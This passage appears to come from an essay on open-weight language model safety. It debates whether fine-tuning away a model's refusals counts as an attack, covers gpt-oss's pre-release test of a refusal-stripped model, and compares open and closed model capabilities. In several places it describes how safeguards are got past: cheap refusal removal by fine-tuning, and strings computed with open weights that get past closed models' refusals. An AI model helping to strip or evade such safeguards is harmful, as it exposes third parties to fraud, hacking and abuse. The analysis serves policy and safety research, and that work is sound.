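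The last column divides the cases differently. The harm in the first three falls on people who rely on the altered model, while in the other three it falls mainly on people who may never use it. The attacker's control over training and the identity of the victim therefore vary independently, and neither word can describe both. This seems to explain much of the disagreement about "causative", which sounds natural to people who stress the change to the model but wrong to people who look for a deceived user.

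### A third value or a separate axis

One way to repair the old taxonomy is to add tampering to the influence axis as a third value beside causative and exploratory. If specificity has two values and there are three kinds of security violation, this small change would increase the number of classes from $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ to $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$. But the three influence values would overlap. A customer of a fine-tuning service supplies training data and also obtains altered weights, so the attack would be both causative and tampering unless the taxonomy had a rule for choosing between them.

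The alternative is to add a separate axis for what an attacker can access and use the influence axis only for what the attacker changes. Four levels of access would cover most cases: requests only, training data, training data and algorithm, and the weights themselves. Many of the resulting 48 classes would be empty. For example, a person who can only send requests cannot normally launch a causative attack, unless the provider trains on its users' conversations.

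Some recent surveys, including the one by Li and colleagues, already record access in this way. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt-based attacks that shares its standard heading with Papernot's paper, classifies attacks first by whether the attacker needs a public interface or control of a local model, then by how they work. It can give one attack several labels. The survey by Huang and colleagues goes further and lists the control that each side has over safety training, fine-tuning, deployment and use. With open weights, the publisher controls only safety training and the user controls the rest. With a service, the provider and user share control of fine-tuning, and the provider controls deployment.

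Recording both sides is useful because a defence depends on what the defender still holds. Cinà and colleagues make the same point about older attacks, where a defender may or may not have the training data, a clean test set, control of the training or the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers too much with a single entry, the "fine-tuning/adaptation adversary", who can supply data, adapters or model updates. It recommends safety tests, scans of adapters, signed updates and restricted fine-tuning services, which help somebody who receives the altered model or hosts the training but would not restrain a person working alone with a downloaded copy.

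An access axis also covers attacks that need the weights but leave them unchanged, such as using an open model to compute a string that gets past a closed model's refusals. This attack counts as exploratory on the influence axis, and only the access axis records that it used open weights.

With the access axis alone, a direct edit would have a clear place on that axis but still none on the influence axis. The wide reading of "causative" gives it one. The main drawback of that reading is that it groups a spammer with a few emails with somebody who can write any weights, but the access axis separates the two. The limits on contaminated data would then apply only to attackers who have access to just part of the data. Combining the access axis with the wide reading seems better than adding a third value to the influence axis, because it keeps the old results tied to the conditions under which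 they hold.

Neither change would identify the victim. Someone who thinks altering one's own copy of a model is not an attack could agree that the access axis correctly describes what the person altering it can do, and still object to calling that person an "attacker".

### What the label changes

The choice of words affects which defences people work on. If removing refusals is classed as poisoning, the natural remedies are filters for uploaded data and training methods that resist bad examples. Huang and colleagues sort existing defences into those applied during safety training, during fine-tuning and afterwards. The last two kinds work only if a provider controls the customer's model, so funding them does little for open weights. Huang and colleagues are openly pessimistic about defending open weights and chose their threat model partly for that reason. A funder who took "harmful fine-tuning"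 to be a single problem might pay for very good protection of fine-tuning services and believe that it also covered downloaded models.

The label "tampering" draws attention to what developers test before release. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks, although anyone could download and fine-tune both models. A developer who thinks of attacks as prompts may stop testing when the prompts stop working. The label also gives developers of closed models a reason to try fine-tuning, which provides a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve and what a thief could do with stolen weights.

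Whether an attacker fine-tunes through a service or holds the weights also affects what counts as a vulnerability. When a customer uses a few examples to remove a model's refusals through a service, the provider's screening and tests have failed. The provider can rerun the job, confirm the fault and fix it for everyone. With open weights, showing only that fine-tuning removes refusals adds little, and the publisher cannot repair copies already downloaded. A report would be more informative if it showed that an attack took far fewer resources than the publisher had claimed.

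Such a report would also have to include the method. Huang and colleagues imagine a user who already has an unsafe model and pretends that it came from a company's release. Nobody could refute this from the model's answers, but the company could run the reported procedure on its published weights and see whether the safeguards fail at the stated cost.

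## Released weights as a transfer of capability

On the capability-transfer view, a developer who publishes weights hands over a capability, and people who later change the model are using what they received. Removing refusals from downloaded weights is therefore not an attack on this view, although the terms "causative attack" and "model tampering" imply that it is.

The view is most convincing for someone who works alone on their own computer. They deceive nobody and break into nothing, because the developer offered the weights to everyone. The developer's own copy still refuses the same requests.

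Often the person who modifies released weights doesn't even break a contract. Lambert (2026) points out in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* that gpt-oss, Qwen and Gemma 4 use the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence. Both licences let people modify and redistribute the models. Llama and MiniMax M3 come with acceptable-use policies, so some uses of an altered copy would breach their terms, but courts have tested few such terms. NIST's definition of misuse enablement refers to the owner's restrictions, and it is hard to see how these could apply when the licence lets everyone change the weights.

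The developer's decision to publish the weights made the model's answers available. Any attack comes later, when someone uses those answers to defraud or injure another person.

### Safety outside the model

Few researchers defend the view in exactly these terms. The closest published argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

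Their reason is that a model seldom has information about how its answers will be used. A phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful file or web page, may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The malicious part is behind the link, outside the text the model writes. Only a model that refused to write any emails would be certain not to help with phishing. A fraudster therefore doesn't need to remove a model's refusals to get such an email, because a model with its safety training intact will write it.

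Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about biological weapons. They argued that the information was already on the internet, that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the organisms and spreading them, and that most questions along the way would concern ordinary biology. They recommended putting most defences where attacks arrive, for example by scanning email and keeping lists of malicious web addresses.

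They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to produce them without knowing the context. They also don't claim that safety training is useless, or that altering a downloaded model is never an attack. But if most safety lies outside the model, as they argue, changing the model removes less of it than the change in refusal rates suggests.

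### A model that never refused

Suppose two developers publish equally capable models. The first trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and a user removes the refusals for a few dollars. The second never trains its model to refuse. Users of both end up with a model that answers dangerous requests. The second developer's users didn't need an attack to get that ability, so it seems odd to attribute the first user's ability to one.

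People usually make this argument about base models, but a chat model with its refusals removed is closer to a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. A base model has not yet learned to answer questions properly. In TamperBench, altered chat versions of Llama 3 gave more harmful answers than altered base versions, apparently because they wrote better ones. That extra skill came from the developer's training, not from the person who removed the refusals.

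What does the removal add to the harm, then? It depends on the comparison. Suppose 1,000 people would use a certain model for fraud if it answered them (the numbers are invented):

| What the developer does | People who get help |
|---|---|
| Does not publish the model | 200, from other models |
| Publishes it with refusals that nobody can remove | 250 |
| Publishes it with refusals that people can remove cheaply | 900 |
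| Publishes it without refusals | 1,000 |

Removing the refusals helps 650 more people than if nobody could remove them, which is a good reason to call removal an attack. But the second row is not a real option, because no developer knows how to make refusals that cannot be removed. The developer can either withhold the model or publish it with removable refusals, and publishing helps 700 more people. Leaving out the safety training would help another 100, who would otherwise have given up rather than remove the refusals. Once somebody else has published an altered copy, most of those 100 no longer need to remove the refusals themselves.

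Most of the harm requires both the release and the removal, so each is a cause of it, and the 650 and the 700 overlap rather than divide one total. The base-model argument shows that the developer should count foreseeable removal as an effect of the release, but it does not show that the removal contributes nothing.

### Marginal risk

The 700 in this example is the marginal risk of the release, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to judge releases by their marginal risk. In earlier work with a larger group, they found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but substantial risk in creating nonconsensual intimate images.

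Such findings go out of date. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, cautions in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that finding such a flaw is only one step, since the attacker still has to get victims to visit a prepared website. Even so, a judgement about hacking from early 2024 is not a reliable basis for deciding whether to release a model now.

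### What OpenAI measured before releasing gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues carried out the most thorough public test of this kind before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They objected that developers of other open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused, although a determined attacker would not use that version. They therefore assumed that the attacker would succeed in removing the refusals, and measured what the model could do afterwards. In the notation used for tamper resistance, they estimated

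$$\Delta = \max_{A:\,c(A)\le B} u\bigl(A(\theta_G)\bigr) - u_{\text{existing}}$$

Here $A$ is any way of changing the published weights $\theta_G$, $c(A)$ is its cost, $B$ is the attacker's budget and $u$ measures ability at a dangerous task. The last term is the ability of the best model that people can already use.

A test of a defence measures whether an attacker can get past it. $\Delta$ would be the same whether removing the refusals took an hour or a month, provided the work stayed within the attacker's budget. A safeguard lowers $\Delta$ only if it prevents the attacker from gaining an ability even with the whole budget, as a gap in the model's knowledge might.

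For biology, the researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with dangerous requests, to do better on biological tasks and to search the web. They compared it with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, and with three open-weight models:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
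| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The last test used 52 procedures that scientists with doctorates had carried out themselves. The procedures were not available online, so the test was hard to pass by searching. The model was still worse than human experts at finding errors. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests. The altered gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 on these, and three to five points more than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could search the web.

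For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Training on 264 of these challenges raised the model's score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

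These results are also a small test of the base-model argument. The original gpt-oss scored zero on the long biology answers because it refused, while the altered version scored above the experts' figure of about 20%, so removing the refusals exposed an ability they had hidden. The other biology tests mostly used harmless stand-in questions, which the original model seldom refused, so improvements there came mainly from the extra training and the web searches. In the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused and further training added little, so an attacker would have gained nearly all the measured hacking ability from the release alone.

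How reassuring the results are depends on whether "existing" models include closed ones such as o3 or only open-weight ones. OpenAI could monitor people who used o3 and close their accounts, so a slightly weaker model that anyone can run in private may still add to the danger. The comparison with other open-weight models better reflects what the release changed, and gpt-oss was slightly ahead of them in some areas. That lead is probably overstated, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same harmful training. But they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple and an attacker could train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

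In the first version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues state that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, they write that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" is limited. The second claim is harder to support with these results, because most of the tests measured skill at harmless tasks and none measured harm. The researchers were also judging their own company's release.

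Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that low marginal risks can add up, so they recommend looking at absolute risk too. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the best model before it, the tenth is 63% more capable than the best model before the first release.

### Objections to the view

A safeguard that people can remove may still be worth having if removing it is expensive. The first term of $\Delta$ grows with the budget $B$, so a release doesn't give everyone the same ability. This hardly matters for ordinary refusals, because removing them costs $200 or less. But if unlocking an ability cost $10 million, it would be misleading to say that the developer had given it to a petty criminal. The capability-transfer view therefore depends on research into tamper resistance to establish how much a release transfers, and to whom.

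*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is a good example of a measure that belongs in the model. Anyone who sees release as a transfer of capability has good reason to support such filtering, since it reduces what the developer transfers.

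Developers also rely on refusals when they tell the public that a model is safe to release. Anyone who fine-tunes the refusals away refutes that claim, even if they harm nobody, and this is adversarial testing in the usual sense. That is a good reason to attack a model before publishing it, but a weaker reason to call every later user who removes the refusals an attacker, particularly if the developer had already assumed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that the refusals would not last.

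The harm to third parties is harder to dismiss. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. The victims agreed to neither the release nor the alteration. A defender of the view can answer that the crime lies in making the images, which is consistent with MITRE's catalogue, where an uncensored model is classified as equipment for a later attack. That answer is weaker for people who alter a model and publish the result, because they are making a release of their own and, by the view's own standard, should answer for the capability they transfer.

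The view is least useful for fine-tuning services, where a customer who removes a model's refusals breaks the provider's rules on the provider's own computers. The customer crosses a boundary, and the provider can end the arrangement. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

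### The gap between closed and open models

Nobody can take back published weights, so it matters how long a dangerous ability exists only in closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards this interval as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading closed model, Claude Fable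 5.2, then scored 368.

The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the frontier by an average of four months in general ability in 2026. The lag in hacking ability appears to be longer. Barry measured it for Epoch in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the British institute AISI measured it in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

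| Source | What it compares | Leading open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, American open models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 average | General ability | Varies | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |

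All these figures measure time from a closed model's public release. Companies may have had the same ability in private before then, so the full interval could be longer, but most defenders cannot use a model before its developer releases it.

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so the preparation time seems to have shrunk. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack on a company's network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

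The main system for reviewing AI models in the United States exempts open-weight models from American companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes this August 2026 framework, under which companies voluntarily submit closed models with leading hacking abilities for government tests before release.

If release is the decision that matters, this exemption covers the wrong models, because a company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a serious problem but can't withdraw published weights. The exemption is easier to defend while open-weight models are less capable than the leading closed ones, because tests of the closed models then give officials several months' notice of what people will be able to download. But those tests reveal little about a particular open model's safeguards, and the exemption would still apply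 if an American open-weight model became the most capable.

The US government also considered banning open models and decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which supports such models. Anthropic and Nvidia had opposed blanket bans in July, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). By mid-October, the government had not banned Chinese open-weight models either. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) describes limits on government purchasing, technical measures against copying American models, and support for American alternatives. Purchasing rules can keep government offices from using a model, but they don't stop criminals from running their own copies.

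Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their own defence. This advice assumes that the abilities will spread, and it places protection outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor wanted.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a closed model's weights is a security breach even if the thief never modifies them, because the developer did not choose to release them. Someone who downloads gpt-oss, by contrast, is allowed to keep it.

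Modifying a stolen model adds less than one might expect. A copied file does not come with the filters, monitoring and account bans that surround a closed model. The thief still has to remove any refusals trained into the weights, but some models may have none. OpenAI had a helpful-only version of o3, which Wallace and colleagues used as a comparison. A thief who took such a model would have no safety training to remove, and the base-model argument would apply exactly.

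An attacker who steals weights also does not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. By Raschka's measure, a thief with a copy of the best publicly available closed model in December 2026 would be about three months ahead of everyone who relied on open weights. Stealing a model that a company had kept private might put the thief further ahead.

People disagree about how much damage such a theft would do. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it warned of severe consequences if hacking abilities like the model's spread to people who would not use them safely. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Lambert, who collected these statements, had argued that a leak would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without causing a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since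 reached a level similar to Mythos, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, he largely held this position but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

The release of GLM-5.3 is an imperfect guide to what a theft of Mythos would have done. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, four months after Mythos was announced, and companies with access to the best closed models could use those months to find and fix flaws. A thief who took Mythos in April would have had the same ability before most of that work was done.
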